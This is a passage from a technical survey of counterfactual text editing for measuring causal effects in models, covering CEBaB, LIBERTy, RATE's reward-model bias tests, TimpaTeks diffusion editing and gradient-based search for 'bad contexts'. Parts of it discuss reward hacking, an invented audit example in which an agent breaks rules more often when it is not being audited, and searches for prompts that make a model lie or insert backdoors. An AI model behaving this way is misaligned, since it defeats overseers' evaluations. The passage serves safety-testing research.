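The human edits are approximations too. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) defines the true counterfactual as what the same diner would have written, in the same circumstances, after a visit that differed in one respect. CEBaB instead uses an edit written by someone else, who was paid 25 cents for it.

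Some of these workers made off-target changes. One pair of edits in CEBaB is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The first was supposed to make the ambiance negative and the second to hide the writer's opinion of it. According to the labels, both succeeded, so the pair counts as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown. The majority rating rises from 1 star to 5, a four-star increase, while the average for that change in ambiance is 0.91 stars. Another worker, who had to make the noise level negative, changed "this is a HOTEL restaurant" to "this is an extremely loud restaurant", which also removed the remark about the hotel.

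Abraham and colleagues could measure some of this variation because two workers had edited the same review towards the same goal in 176 cases. The majority ratings of most pairs differed by at most one star, and their average ratings were usually closer. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the variation has no major impact, which is reasonable for averages over hundreds of reviews. For a single review, however, one star is more than the average effect of changing the opinion of the noise level from negative to positive.

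An infilling model could score lower for changing less than the human editor did. If it wrote "this is an extremely loud HOTEL restaurant", its cleaner edit could lead to a different estimate from the human edit.

### Answer keys from a known causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace human editors with a causal model they designed. Its equations compute each feature of an imaginary person from the features that influence it, plus random noise. GPT-4o then turns the features into a text of 300 to 350 words, following a fixed template and persona. The three datasets contain interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and personal statements by job applicants.

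In the nurse dataset, the department depends on gender G (0 for female, 1 for male) and race R:

D = round(0.5·G + 0.4·R + 0.4 + noise)

One interview is with James, an African American man (R = 0) in the psychiatric department (D = 2). If his noise term is 0.8, the sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2. To make James a woman, the program keeps the noise and sets G to 0. The sum becomes 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. GPT-4o then writes the interview again with the new gender and department, using the same template and persona, without random sampling.

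The result of Gat and colleagues reversed when checked against this answer key. Toker and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write the edits, and measured the average error and how often a method put two effects in the right order. Guessing would score about 0.5 on the second measure.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted features | 0.45 | 0.69 |
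| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Toker and colleagues argue that models score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors, which is easy with short texts, and that generated edits do worse when the answer key comes from the process that produced the data. This explanation fits the results, but the comparison also favours matching in other ways. GPT-4o wrote both the key and the pool of possible matches, while a different model wrote the edits. The best matching method relies on a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and its error was 0.16 when the target model was another DeBERTa fine-tuned for the same task. When the target was GPT-4o, the error was 0.48 for matching and 0.58 for the edits, although matching still ordered the effects much better (0.70 against 0.49).

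LIBERTy also measures a different effect from the one a safety tester usually wants. Changing James's gender also moves him to another department, so the answer key includes the influence of both changes, called the total effect. The direct effect is that of gender alone, with the department held fixed. A tester who wants to know which line of a prompt triggers misbehaviour needs the direct effect, which infilled edits aim to measure. LIBERTy would count a perfect edit of this kind as wrong whenever other features were supposed to change too.

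In practice, holding the other features fixed did not hurt when Toker and colleagues tried four prompts for Gemini on the job applications, with three target models. They describe a prompt that lets downstream features change as the best, but in their table the prompt that fixes all other features did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and a correct order 58% of the time against 54%. When downstream features could change, Gemini had to predict how, and a wrong prediction may add more error than leaving them unchanged.

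LIBERTy's equations are exact, but GPT-4o rewrites the whole document for each counterfactual, so wording can change far from the feature being edited. Human checkers found 94.2% of the intended feature values in the texts, but only 84.7% in the job applications.

### No score yet for infilling

No known study has scored an infilling method against CEBaB or LIBERTy. None of LIBERTy's eight methods uses infilling. In *TimpaTeks*, Diandaru, Elshabrawy and colleagues (2026) edit text with a masked diffusion model, but they tested it on other datasets, where they measured how successfully it changed the text and how well it preserved the original.

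Other benchmarks do not fill the gap. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) uses a synthetic dataset, in which explicit changes to the text supply the correct answer, to test changes to a model's internal representations. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) has a language model generate data under a user-specified causal graph to test statistical estimators. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates the effects of concepts from a model's answers to original and altered questions, so it has no separate key for checking the alterations.

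Even a good score on CEBaB would be limited evidence about safety tests. Its reviews are short, and each aspect often has its own phrase that an editor can change without touching the rest. The target models process the review once and return five probabilities. An agent may process thousands of tokens, take many steps and behave differently on every run, so a tester has to estimate f(x) from repeated runs. In the invented audit example, with 200 runs per version, two edits with the same true effect would typically give estimates 2 or 3 percentage points apart. An answer key for such prompts would need many more runs, as well as several human edits of each prompt to show how much the editors disagree.

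## Left-to-right rewrites and the double-rewrite correction in RATE

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber et al., ICML 2025) rewrites each text twice. This is meant to cancel out the unintended changes that a model makes in every text it rewrites, such as correcting the spelling.

RATE tests reward models. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores in place of human judgements, either to pick the best of several responses or to train a language model towards higher-scoring ones. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula for turning two scores into the probability that response 1 is preferable to response 2:

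P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

A language model trained this way learns whatever raises the score. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a longer or more confident response can earn a higher reward even when it is less correct, so training produces long, confident answers instead of good ones. This is called reward hacking. To prevent it, developers need to know which features a reward model rewards.

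### Why labelled groups and single rewrites mislead

The simplest way to test whether a reward model rewards an attribute such as helpfulness is to label existing responses as helpful or unhelpful and compare the average reward of the two groups. But length confounds this comparison because helpful responses tend to be longer. A model that rewards only length would therefore appear to reward helpfulness.

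Rewriting avoids the problem by changing the feature within each response. Reber and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to, for example, make a response positive "but change *nothing* else". It often made other changes anyway, including removing HTML tags from reviews it was supposed to shorten, tidying formatting and adopting a slightly formal tone.

RATE includes a test of whether starting a movie review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it presumably does not. A review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, "Great to see some of my favorite stars", and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the score rose because GPT-4o also fixed the spelling. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, "It was great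 to see some of my favorite stars", and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero.

### Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

Let R be the reward, y the original response, and Re(y, w) a rewrite of y with the feature present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0). For an original that has the feature, RATE estimates the effect as

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

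and for an original that lacks it, as

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

In both cases the version with the feature comes first, and GPT-4o wrote both versions. RATE averages the two groups separately, then combines the averages, weighted by group size. The separate averages are also useful because making a helpful response worse may change the reward by a different amount than making an unhelpful one better.

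Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for positive sentiment and 1 point for clean spelling, so the true effect of sentiment is 2 points. All the originals contain typos, and the rewriter always fixes them. The second rewrite corrects for the effect of these spelling fixes.

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive original | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
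| Negative original | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

With one rewrite, the rewritten text always gets the point for spelling, so the measured effect is too small for positive originals (1) and too large for negative ones (3). With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the average is 2. If 80% of the originals are positive, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

A balanced sample is also not enough if the typos are unevenly distributed. If only the positive originals contain typos, the negative originals score 1 and their single-rewrite estimate is 3 − 1 = 2. The average over a balanced sample is then 1.5. The double-rewrite estimate is 2 in every case.

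### When the correction is exact

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions about the rewriter and the reward model. They describe a response by the target feature W, the properties Z that rewriting preserves (such as topic and language), and the properties ξ that it may change (such as spelling and wording).

The assumption about the rewriter is that it draws ξ from the same distribution every time, whichever way it is changing the feature and whether the text is an original or already a rewrite. The assumption about the reward model is that ξ contributes a separate amount to the score:

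R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ)

Both parts may also depend on the prompt. Let m be the average of R₂ over rewrites. A rewrite with the feature then has an expected reward of R₁(1, Z) + m, and one without it has R₁(0, Z) + m. Subtracting the second from the first leaves R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z), the true effect for that response. The theorem also requires that rewards are bounded and that the responses are a random sample from a population that includes responses with and without the feature. Under these conditions, RATE's estimates are right on average, and their typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of responses halves it.

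The proof fails if errors depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the invented rewriter writes more elegantly when it makes a text positive, and the reward model gives half a point for elegance. Every positive rewrite then scores 3.5 and every negative one still scores 1, so RATE estimates the effect as 2.5.

It also fails if the reward for spelling depends on sentiment. Suppose clean spelling adds one point only in positive reviews. Changing only the sentiment of a review with typos then changes the reward by 2. But RATE compares a clean positive review, which scores 3, with a clean negative one, which scores 0. The resulting estimate of 3 is correct for clean reviews but wrong for the reviews in the sample.

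### Tests with known and unknown effects

In the vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and varied the share of words affected. They scored the reviews with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a public reward model. As the typos increased, the comparison of labelled groups and the single-rewrite estimate moved further below zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

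GPT-4o did not always fix every typo. In one review it corrected only the first sentence, leaving typos such as "aMny ealry reviewers", and the second rewrite kept them. On another reward model, ArmoRM, the original scored 0.052 and both rewrites scored 0.062, so the correction still worked. The proof assumes that each rewrite draws its errors afresh, but errors that pass unchanged from the first rewrite to the second also cancel.

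The next test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should depend little on a review's length. Reber and colleagues selected just over 9,000 movie reviews in eleven mixes. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The estimate from comparing labelled groups changed greatly as the mix became more extreme. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate did not change.

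A similar test used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, and made helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity. As the correlation increased, the apparent effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores rose when estimated by comparing the labelled groups. It stayed nearly constant when estimated from rewrites, and was slightly more stable with two rewrites than with one. The true effect is unknown, so the test shows that RATE is stable but not whether it is accurate.

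On three leading public reward models, comparing labelled groups gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was designed to correct several biases in FsfairX, including its preference for long responses. Measured with RATE, this improvement seems smaller than it first appears, and the NCSOFT model may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the "length bias" in reward models may come from how people measure it. The method is also cheap, as rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice cost about $60.

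The random samples in the paper's appendix include eight answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations, with their ArmoRM scores. The longer version scores higher in all eight comparisons between an original and its first rewrite, by 0.019 on average. In comparisons between the two rewrites, the longer version scores higher in five of the eight, and the average difference is only 0.002.

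Four of these originals were short and four were long, so a fixed bonus for being rewritten would have cancelled out in the single-rewrite average. But the short originals gained 0.025 on average from being rewritten twice, while the long ones lost 0.009. The short originals may have been sloppier, which is the kind of confounding that RATE removes. Or the long originals may have lost content when GPT-4o shortened them, which a second rewrite cannot restore.

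### Errors that a second rewrite leaves in place

Lost content is a clear problem in another of the paper's samples. A user asked for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original response listed five. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Asked to make that more helpful, it offered songs the user might enjoy exploring but named none. The three responses scored 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068, so the estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.043 with one rewrite and 0.009 with two. The original response was helpful mostly because of the list, so the single-rewrite estimate is probably closer to the truth.

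This may be common for helpfulness. Seven of the eight HelpSteer responses sampled for this feature were originally helpful, and their average effect is 0.038 with one rewrite and almost exactly zero with two. In one case, GPT-4o reduced a summary of anxiety treatments to "There are pills and talking." In its second rewrite, it asked the user what they needed to know about pills. Seven responses are too few for a reliable average, but they suggest that RATE's small effects for helpfulness partly reflect information that the first rewrite removed.

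The second rewrite can also overshoot. A fairly positive review of the film *Such a Long Journey* praised the acting but called the story "a jumble of subplots". After the review was rewritten as negative and then as positive again, it called the story "a masterful blend of narratives". RATE treats sentiment as either positive or negative, so it counts mild and extreme praise as the same feature.

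Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrites to measure five biases, with 100 questions for each. Four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of comparisons. The models chose the more verbose version 60.1% of the time and the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time. The preference for length is compatible with Reber and colleagues' results, because a model can choose longer responses fairly often while giving them only a little more reward.

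However, the paper's example of a length edit also adds jargon and information. A short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one about "cardiovascular system functionality" and "cortisol levels", with a new recommendation of 30 minutes a day. Lengthening introduces these changes but shortening does not, so a second rewrite does not cancel them.

Some errors also grow with each rewrite. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or simplify sentences from research papers and radiology reports. Most models raised a claim's certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first rewrite. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues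 (2024) found similar drifts in toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length when models passed texts along a chain.

RATE compares a text that the model has rewritten once with one that it has rewritten twice, so this kind of drift affects its estimates. Let b₁ be the average change in reward from the off-target changes after one rewrite, b₂ the change after two, and τ the true effect:

| | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
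|---|---|---|
| Original has the feature | τ − b₁ | τ + (b₂ − b₁) |
| Original lacks the feature | τ + b₁ | τ − (b₂ − b₁) |

The correction therefore replaces an error of b₁ with one of b₂ − b₁. If most of the drift happens in the first rewrite, little error remains. For the medical sentences, the first paraphrase added 20 points and the four later ones added an average of about 5 each, so the second rewrite might leave about a quarter of the error. This remaining error has opposite signs in the two groups and cancels in a balanced sample if the drift is the same for both.

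### Comparing one fill with another

Reber and colleagues tested only full rewrites, so any conclusion about infilling is an inference from their results. An infilling model keeps everything outside the gap identical. In the invented example, it would replace the words that express sentiment and leave typos elsewhere in place. A review with typos would then score 2 when positive and 0 when negative, so a single edit would give the true effect. The result would still be correct if clean spelling mattered only in positive reviews, because the spelling outside the gap stays the same. A full rewrite may also leave the rest of a text unchanged, but the tester has to check every sentence to find out.

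Inside the gap, infilling has the same problem as rewriting. A person usually wrote the original words and a model wrote the fill, and a target model may react to that difference. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges prefer machine-written summaries to human ones, even when a smaller model wrote them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models give higher or lower scores to the styles of particular language models. This accounted for about 1% of the variation in their rankings on average, and for 4% to 16% with individual models.

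Text from masked diffusion models may differ less from human writing. In *Can You Detect the Difference?*, LLaDA's text was close to human text in perplexity and burstiness (how much the text varies from sentence to sentence). But that study looked at whole texts, and a fill that sounds human may still not sound like the person who wrote the rest of the prompt.

A fair test therefore compares one fill with another. Suppose the reward model in the invented example adds half a point for machine-written phrasing. A positive original scores 2 and a negative fill scores 0.5, so the effect looks like 1.5. A positive fill scores 2.5, and comparing it with the negative fill gives the correct effect of 2.

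Infilling also makes this comparison simpler than it is in RATE. The tester masks the span once and has the model fill it twice, with the feature and without it. Each fill is one step away from the original, so neither carries over content losses or drift from the other. If the tester instead asks for full positive and negative rewrites of a review that is already positive, the model may exaggerate the praise in one and reverse it in the other. A mask hides the original wording, so both fills start from the same text.

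The surrounding text can still favour one of the fills. The rest of a positive review suits a positive fill and may clash with a negative one, and the clash may affect the target model's score. If it lowers the score by c points, the estimate is τ + c for reviews that were originally positive and τ − c for those that were originally negative. Including equal numbers of both cancels the error if the clash lowers the score by the same amount in each direction.

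The same principle applies when developers use edits for training. To reduce a bias, *RewardExplainer* (2026) leaves the preferred response unchanged, has a model add the bias to the rejected one, and trains the reward model on the pair. The reward model could lower its loss by learning to penalise the rewriter's style instead of the bias. For two BiasReducer features, verbosity and emoji use, Liu and colleagues subtract the effect of a matched control rewrite, which should remove much of the effect of the rewriter's style.

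*Compared to What?* uses paraphrase controls to show how much wording alone can change a model's answers. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when the patient's gender changed and to 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the control, the first figure could be mistaken for evidence of bias. When the study reanalysed an earlier benchmark of medical decisions with such controls, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect beyond that of paraphrasing. Even with the controls, gender clearly influenced how models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

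For the audit line in the customer-service prompt, the tester would therefore compare several fills that announce an audit with several fills of similar length that do not, instead of comparing either set with the original line.

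## Editing in place compared with rewriting in TimpaTeks

Comparing two fills works only if the gap covers every word that carries the feature. A tester can mark a single audit line by hand, but a formal tone or a favourable opinion may be spread across a whole document. TimpaTeks, which Diandaru and colleagues released in June 2026 and rewrote in October, chooses the words automatically and uses a masked diffusion model to replace them. The October version also tests full rewrites by left-to-right models, making it the most direct known comparison of editing in place and rewriting.

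### Choosing which words to replace

TimpaTeks starts from two short prompts. The base prompt is neutral or fits the original text, and the target prompt describes the text the user wants. An ordinary left-to-right model reads the original text after each prompt and gives the probability of every token. For token xᵢ, the change is

Δᵢ = log p(xᵢ | target prompt, earlier tokens) − log p(xᵢ | base prompt, earlier tokens)

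A negative value means that the token fits the target prompt less well. The program adds up the values for all the tokens in a word to get Δ_w, then masks the word with probability

p_w = tanh( max(0, −Δ_w − m) / τ )

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The margin m prevents masking of words whose probability hardly changes, and τ sets how quickly the chance of masking rises beyond that margin. Diandaru and colleagues chose m = 0.1 and τ = 0.5 using ten validation texts. With these values, a word always stays if its probability falls by less than about 10%, and has an even chance of being replaced if its probability falls by about 31%.

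Their illustration uses the sentence "Amazing movie! Possibly the best movie I've ever watched". The base prompt describes a generous movie critic and the target prompt a mean one. With invented probabilities, the calculation for four of the words looks like this:

| Word | Probability, generous critic | Probability, mean critic | Δ_w | Chance of masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing | 0.020 | 0.004 | −1.61 | 99.5% |
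| Possibly | 0.050 | 0.040 | −0.22 | 24% |
| best | 0.300 | 0.150 | −0.69 | 83% |
| watched | 0.300 | 0.280 | −0.07 | 0% |

If the other words are safe, the program masks exactly "Amazing" and "best" about 63% of the time (0.995 × 0.83 × 0.76). LLaDA-8B-Instruct then fills the two gaps, conditioned on the target prompt, and might produce "Terrible movie! Possibly the worst movie I've ever watched".

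Diandaru and colleagues could have used LLaDA for the scores too, but it would have had to mask and predict each token separately. A 40-token text would need 80 passes for the two prompts, compared with two for the left-to-right model. However, a left-to-right model scores each word using only the words before it. "Best" comes after "Amazing movie!", which makes more praise likely even under the mean-critic prompt, so the probability of "best" falls less than it otherwise would. This could leave later mentions of a feature in place. Input marginalisation had a similar problem with words that were predictable from context.

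### Results against full rewrites

The tests used three datasets. For IMDB movie reviews, the task was to turn positive reviews negative and vice versa. CatDog has 2,626 sentences about cats or dogs, written by a Mistral model and averaging 29 words, and the task was to swap the animal. The ELI5 test set has 100 technical explanations of about 40 words each, and the task was to rewrite each one for a five-year-old, a high-school student and a reader with a PhD. This ELI5 is a different dataset from the one in Reber and colleagues' samples.

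Diandaru and colleagues compared TimpaTeks with a version that masks every word beyond the margin and another that masks words at random. They also instructed LLaDA to rewrite each text in full. Another method, TimpaSteer, uses LLaDA's internal activity to choose which words to mask, and steers the fills by adding a direction that separates the two concepts, such as "cat" and "dog". TimpaSteer also had three versions, bringing the number of diffusion-based conditions to seven. GPT-6 Astra and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B produced the left-to-right rewrites.

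Both left-to-right models were better at making the requested change than any of the seven diffusion-based conditions on every dataset, and the differences were statistically significant. TimpaTeks changed the animal in somewhat over 80% of the CatDog texts.

On ELI5, success means that the three versions are in the intended order of difficulty. The order error is the average distance between each version's rank and its intended rank. It is 0 for a perfect ranking, 0.67 when two neighbouring versions are swapped, and 0.89 on average for random rankings.

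| Method | Order error on ELI5 |
|---|---|
| LLaDA rewrites the whole text | 0.084 |
| TimpaTeks, masking every word beyond the margin | 0.282 |
| Random masking | 0.664 |
| TimpaSteer | 0.924 |

TimpaSteer did no better than chance, partly because 43% of its outputs were exact copies of the original. Targeted masking did much better than random masking, so the likelihood scores are useful for finding relevant words. However, the paper describes the random control once as masking the same number of words as TimpaTeks and once as masking half of all words. If the second description is right, the two methods also differed in how much text they replaced.

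Diandaru and colleagues attribute the left-to-right models' lead largely to better training, since developers have invested far more in such models. This is plausible for GPT-6 Astra, but it cannot explain why LLaDA's full rewrites also had a much lower order error than its edits in place, because the same model produced both. Keeping most of the original words made the change harder to complete.

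### How much of the original survives

According to the paper's abstract, targeted editing achieves the change with "only the minimal, necessary edits", but none of the main measures counts how many words changed. Instead, GPT-4.1 mini graded each edited text on faithfulness (whether it kept the original content) and structure (whether it kept the original organisation and grammar). On ELI5, it also graded factual accuracy.

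By these measures, editing in place had no general advantage over a strong rewriting model. On IMDB and CatDog, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.5-9B both preserved structure significantly better than all seven diffusion-based conditions, but neither had a significant lead in faithfulness. On ELI5, they won 13 of their 14 faithfulness comparisons, but TimpaTeks came close to GPT-6 Astra and did better than Qwen3.5-9B on the other two measures, factual accuracy and structure.

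The case for editing in place is stronger when LLaDA does both the editing and the rewriting. On IMDB, its full rewrites of movie reviews had the lowest faithfulness of any method, even though the instruction asked it to preserve the original's spirit, organisation and level of detail. But on CatDog, its rewrites preserved structure better than any other diffusion-based method. Swapping an animal often means changing one word, so a full rewrite can copy the rest, whereas reversing an opinion affects many words and makes the model more likely to start afresh.

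Examples from the June version of the paper show the same difference. In that version, TimpaTeks also steered LLaDA's internal activity, and the full rewrites came from the base version of LLaDA. One sentence described a dog running in an open field. The full rewrite only changed "dog" to "cat", while TimpaTeks moved the scene to a "serene backyard" and had the cat walk with a bounce in its step. For a review of a musical, the full rewrite replaced the original with a few generic complaints. TimpaTeks kept the order of the points but replaced the praise for Ron Moody as Fagin with criticism of "Ron Jeremy as a dog".

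The faithfulness scores also favour failed edits. The grading instructions lower the score when a rewrite contradicts the central meaning of the original, as a successful change of sentiment does, while an exact copy counts as perfectly faithful. Diandaru and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with successful edits only. They still found that TimpaTeks balanced success and preservation, but to a lesser degree.

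The success scores may be biased in the other direction. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose which words TimpaTeks should mask, and it also judged whether the finished text on IMDB and CatDog had the new sentiment or animal. The words this model associates with the old label are therefore the most likely to be removed before it judges the text. Pham and colleagues found a similar overlap between attribution methods and the measures used to score them. No people rated the edits, and every diffusion-based result comes from LLaDA.

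### Why preserving text is not enough

Even edits that Diandaru and colleagues present as good examples contain off-target changes. One positive review praised a film's "shakespearian language" and ranked it among the best from Troma, a studio known for low-budget films. The negative version instead mentions "the music and the language" and drops the reference to Troma. In a CatDog example, a cat's "round paws" became a dog's "gentle touch", although dogs also have paws.

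The scoring formula makes such changes likely. It measures whether a word is less probable after the target prompt, which can happen even if the word does not express the feature. For example, a mean critic may be less likely to mention Shakespeare. MiCE's editor has the same weakness.

For a controlled edit, the two prompts should therefore differ as little as possible. The prompt "You are a harsh movie critic who always gives negative reviews" describes a personality as well as an opinion. In the audit example, the base prompt could ask for customer-service instructions that mention an audit, and the target prompt for the same instructions without the mention. The likelihood scores could then help the tester find related phrases, such as a later mention of "the audit team".

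Diandaru and colleagues also inspected 100 apparent failures from IMDB and CatDog. In 50% of them, TimpaTeks had masked too few words, for example leaving some praise in a negative review. In another 42%, it had changed the main word but not enough of the context, which could produce a cat guiding a blind owner, for instance. The remaining 8% had drifted to unrelated content. They consider this pattern of failure cautious because an incomplete change is easier to notice and repair than an uncontrolled one. When traces of the old feature remain, they suggest masking a wider area and trying again.

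A tester would still have to discard incomplete edits, because they dilute the measured effect just as fills with a new audit notice do. The cat that guides a blind owner is a less clear case. The edit is complete if the tester wants the direct effect of the animal, but not if the tester wants the total effect, which includes any change of activity. Even if the tester wants only the direct effect, the target model may react to how odd the sentence is.

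The inspection also covered only failures. The lost reference to Troma occurred in a successful edit, and the study does not count such changes.

The study measures how much text each method preserves, but it never gives the edited texts to a target model, so it doesn't test whether the edits give a correct treatment effect. In the invented audit example, an editor could replace "audited" with "deleted" and keep every other word in the prompt. But the new sentence suggests that no record will survive, which might raise the rate of rule-breaking to 24%, above the 20% without any notice. The audit notice would then appear to reduce rule-breaking by 13 points instead of 9. A full rewrite that removed the notice and changed twenty harmless words would preserve less of the text but could still give the correct effect.

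### Models that can insert, delete and revise

TimpaTeks gives every fill the same number of tokens as the words it replaces. This rules out some of the smallest edits, such as changing "will be audited" to "will not be audited", which adds a word. Three other papers from late 2026 describe more flexible editing, aimed at improving a model's answers in areas such as mathematics and programming. None of them tests edits that change one feature of an existing text.

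In *DELA*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the diffusion model unchanged and train a separate controller, with about 200 million parameters, to edit its drafts. At each step, the controller can insert masks at a chosen position, delete a span, remask some existing tokens, or stop. The diffusion model then fills any masks. The controller can therefore add the "not" in the example above by inserting masks at one position, and it can stop without making changes when a text needs none.

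On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, DELA raised the number of correct programs written by LLaDA 1.5 from 61 to 70. It edited only 15 drafts and changed a median of 12 tokens in each, about 6% of the draft. Of its 27 actions, 24 masked existing tokens again, much as Yao does with doubtful ones, two were insertions, and one was a deletion. A version that could not insert or delete still got 67 programs right, so the ability to change length added little here.

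The controller had to learn restraint. After the first stage of training, which mainly taught it to carry out edits, it changed all 164 programs, broke 43 correct ones and repaired none. Later stages rewarded it for edits that improved the text and, eventually, for correct answers. If a safety tester rewarded such a controller for changing the target model's behaviour, training would select edits by their outcome. It would be safer to reward the controller for removing the feature with few other changes, as judged by a separate classifier.

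In *Beyond Replacement*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) build insertion and deletion into the diffusion model itself. They started from LLaDA2.1 (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which can replace tokens it has already written, but only in their existing positions. If a token is missing, every later token is one position too early, and correcting a passage of N tokens may take N replacements. Wang and colleagues added two special outputs. One deletes the token at its own position, and the other inserts a new mask just before that token. They call this Levenshtein editing, after the standard measure of how many insertions, deletions and replacements separate two texts.

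In one demonstration, inserting the stray token "rumah" between "blue" and "fiber" pushed the word "white" off the end of the passage. The model deleted the token, which moved the rest back into place, and then filled the free position at the end with "white". Levenshtein editing raised the average score on twelve benchmarks from 54.86 to 57.10, with improvements on seven. When the model had to fill every mask in a block at once and repair the errors afterwards, it raised the average from 27.52 to 47.19.

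The same freedom makes it harder to keep the surrounding text fixed. By default, the model accepts every change it proposes to the visible tokens in the block it is writing, including mistaken ones. When Wang and colleagues put the stray token "Ric" before "fiber", the model completed it as "Richet" and overwrote "fiber". A tester's program would have to freeze everything outside the gap, as with LLaDA2.1, and also track the gap's boundaries, which move with each insertion or deletion.

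Insertions are also difficult because each block holds exactly 32 tokens. When the model adds a token to a full block, the block's last token drops out. This does little harm when the model is writing new text, since it can write the lost token again in the next block. When the model edits a finished prompt, the tester's program would have to carry that token over, or the edit would delete a word that should have stayed.

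*LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents lookahead editing, which is meant to prevent early mistakes from becoming permanent and does not change the length of a text. The model drafts all the missing tokens in a block and revises the draft several times before settling on any of them. It then places the tokens it is most confident about, which can no longer change, and repeats the process for the rest.

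Zhou and colleagues compared this with standard masked-diffusion training on the same data. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 45.4 to 56.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 60.8 to 68.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 43.3% with two rounds of revision and dropped considerably with three or four.

An advantage of this approach for controlled edits is that all revision takes place in a temporary draft. The model can reconsider the whole fill, for instance to make a name agree with a later pronoun, without changing the words around it. But it works in blocks of 32 tokens and has no access to the text after the current block. DELA makes its final edits to a complete draft, so it is better suited to filling a gap in the middle of a long prompt, provided the tester restricts the controller to that gap.

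## Token-gradient search with and without infilling in ContextBench

TimpaTeks makes the changes a user asks for, but a safety tester often doesn't know what change would make the model misbehave, because it has behaved well in every prompt so far. Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) treat this as a search problem in *Eliciting bad contexts*. The tester starts with a context A, in which the model behaves well, and looks for a related context B, in which it would lie, ignore a security bug or insert a backdoor in code.

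They assumed that the model "knows" about B, in the sense that it would name B if it were honest. A tester can easily check a proposed B by running the model and reading the output, but finding one is hard, and they expected this to require access to the model's internals. Bloom suggested locating an internal direction linked to the bad behaviour, then searching for a text that activates it, perhaps starting from the original context.

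One reader objected that enough optimisation can make a language model say almost anything. The reader cited research in which controlling the internal vector at a single position was enough to dictate about 124 output tokens half the time. Swapping real tokens gives less control, but the objection still applies. If a search can force bad output from any model, we learn little from its success about how this model would behave by itself. Irving, Bloom and Korbak had already conceded that jailbreaks, inputs built to defeat a model's safeguards, make a "bad context" harder to define.

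A reply in the same discussion suggested limiting the search to plausible inputs, as judged by perplexity. Another commenter wanted fluent text that also describes a situation believable to the model, and wanted the model to reason about that situation as it would in a real case before misbehaving. Perplexity is much easier to measure than either of these conditions, and is close to what the later experiments used.

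### How the gradient search works

Bloom's candidate for the second step was Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) introduced in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. It is a form of feature visualisation, a technique from image recognition in which researchers adjust an image until part of a network responds as strongly as possible. The result suggests what that part detects. Text is harder to optimise because a program has to replace whole tokens, whereas it can change a pixel's colour slightly.

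EPO uses gradients to choose which token replacements to try. In the original experiments, it started with eight prompts of 12 random tokens each. For every position in a prompt, it used the target model's gradients to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would change the score, and kept the 512 most promising. It then made 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token swapped, and ran the model on all 256. The best variants became the next eight prompts. After 300 rounds, which took about 200 seconds, EPO had tried nearly 77,000 prompts.

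The score combines the model's response with fluency. The search minimises

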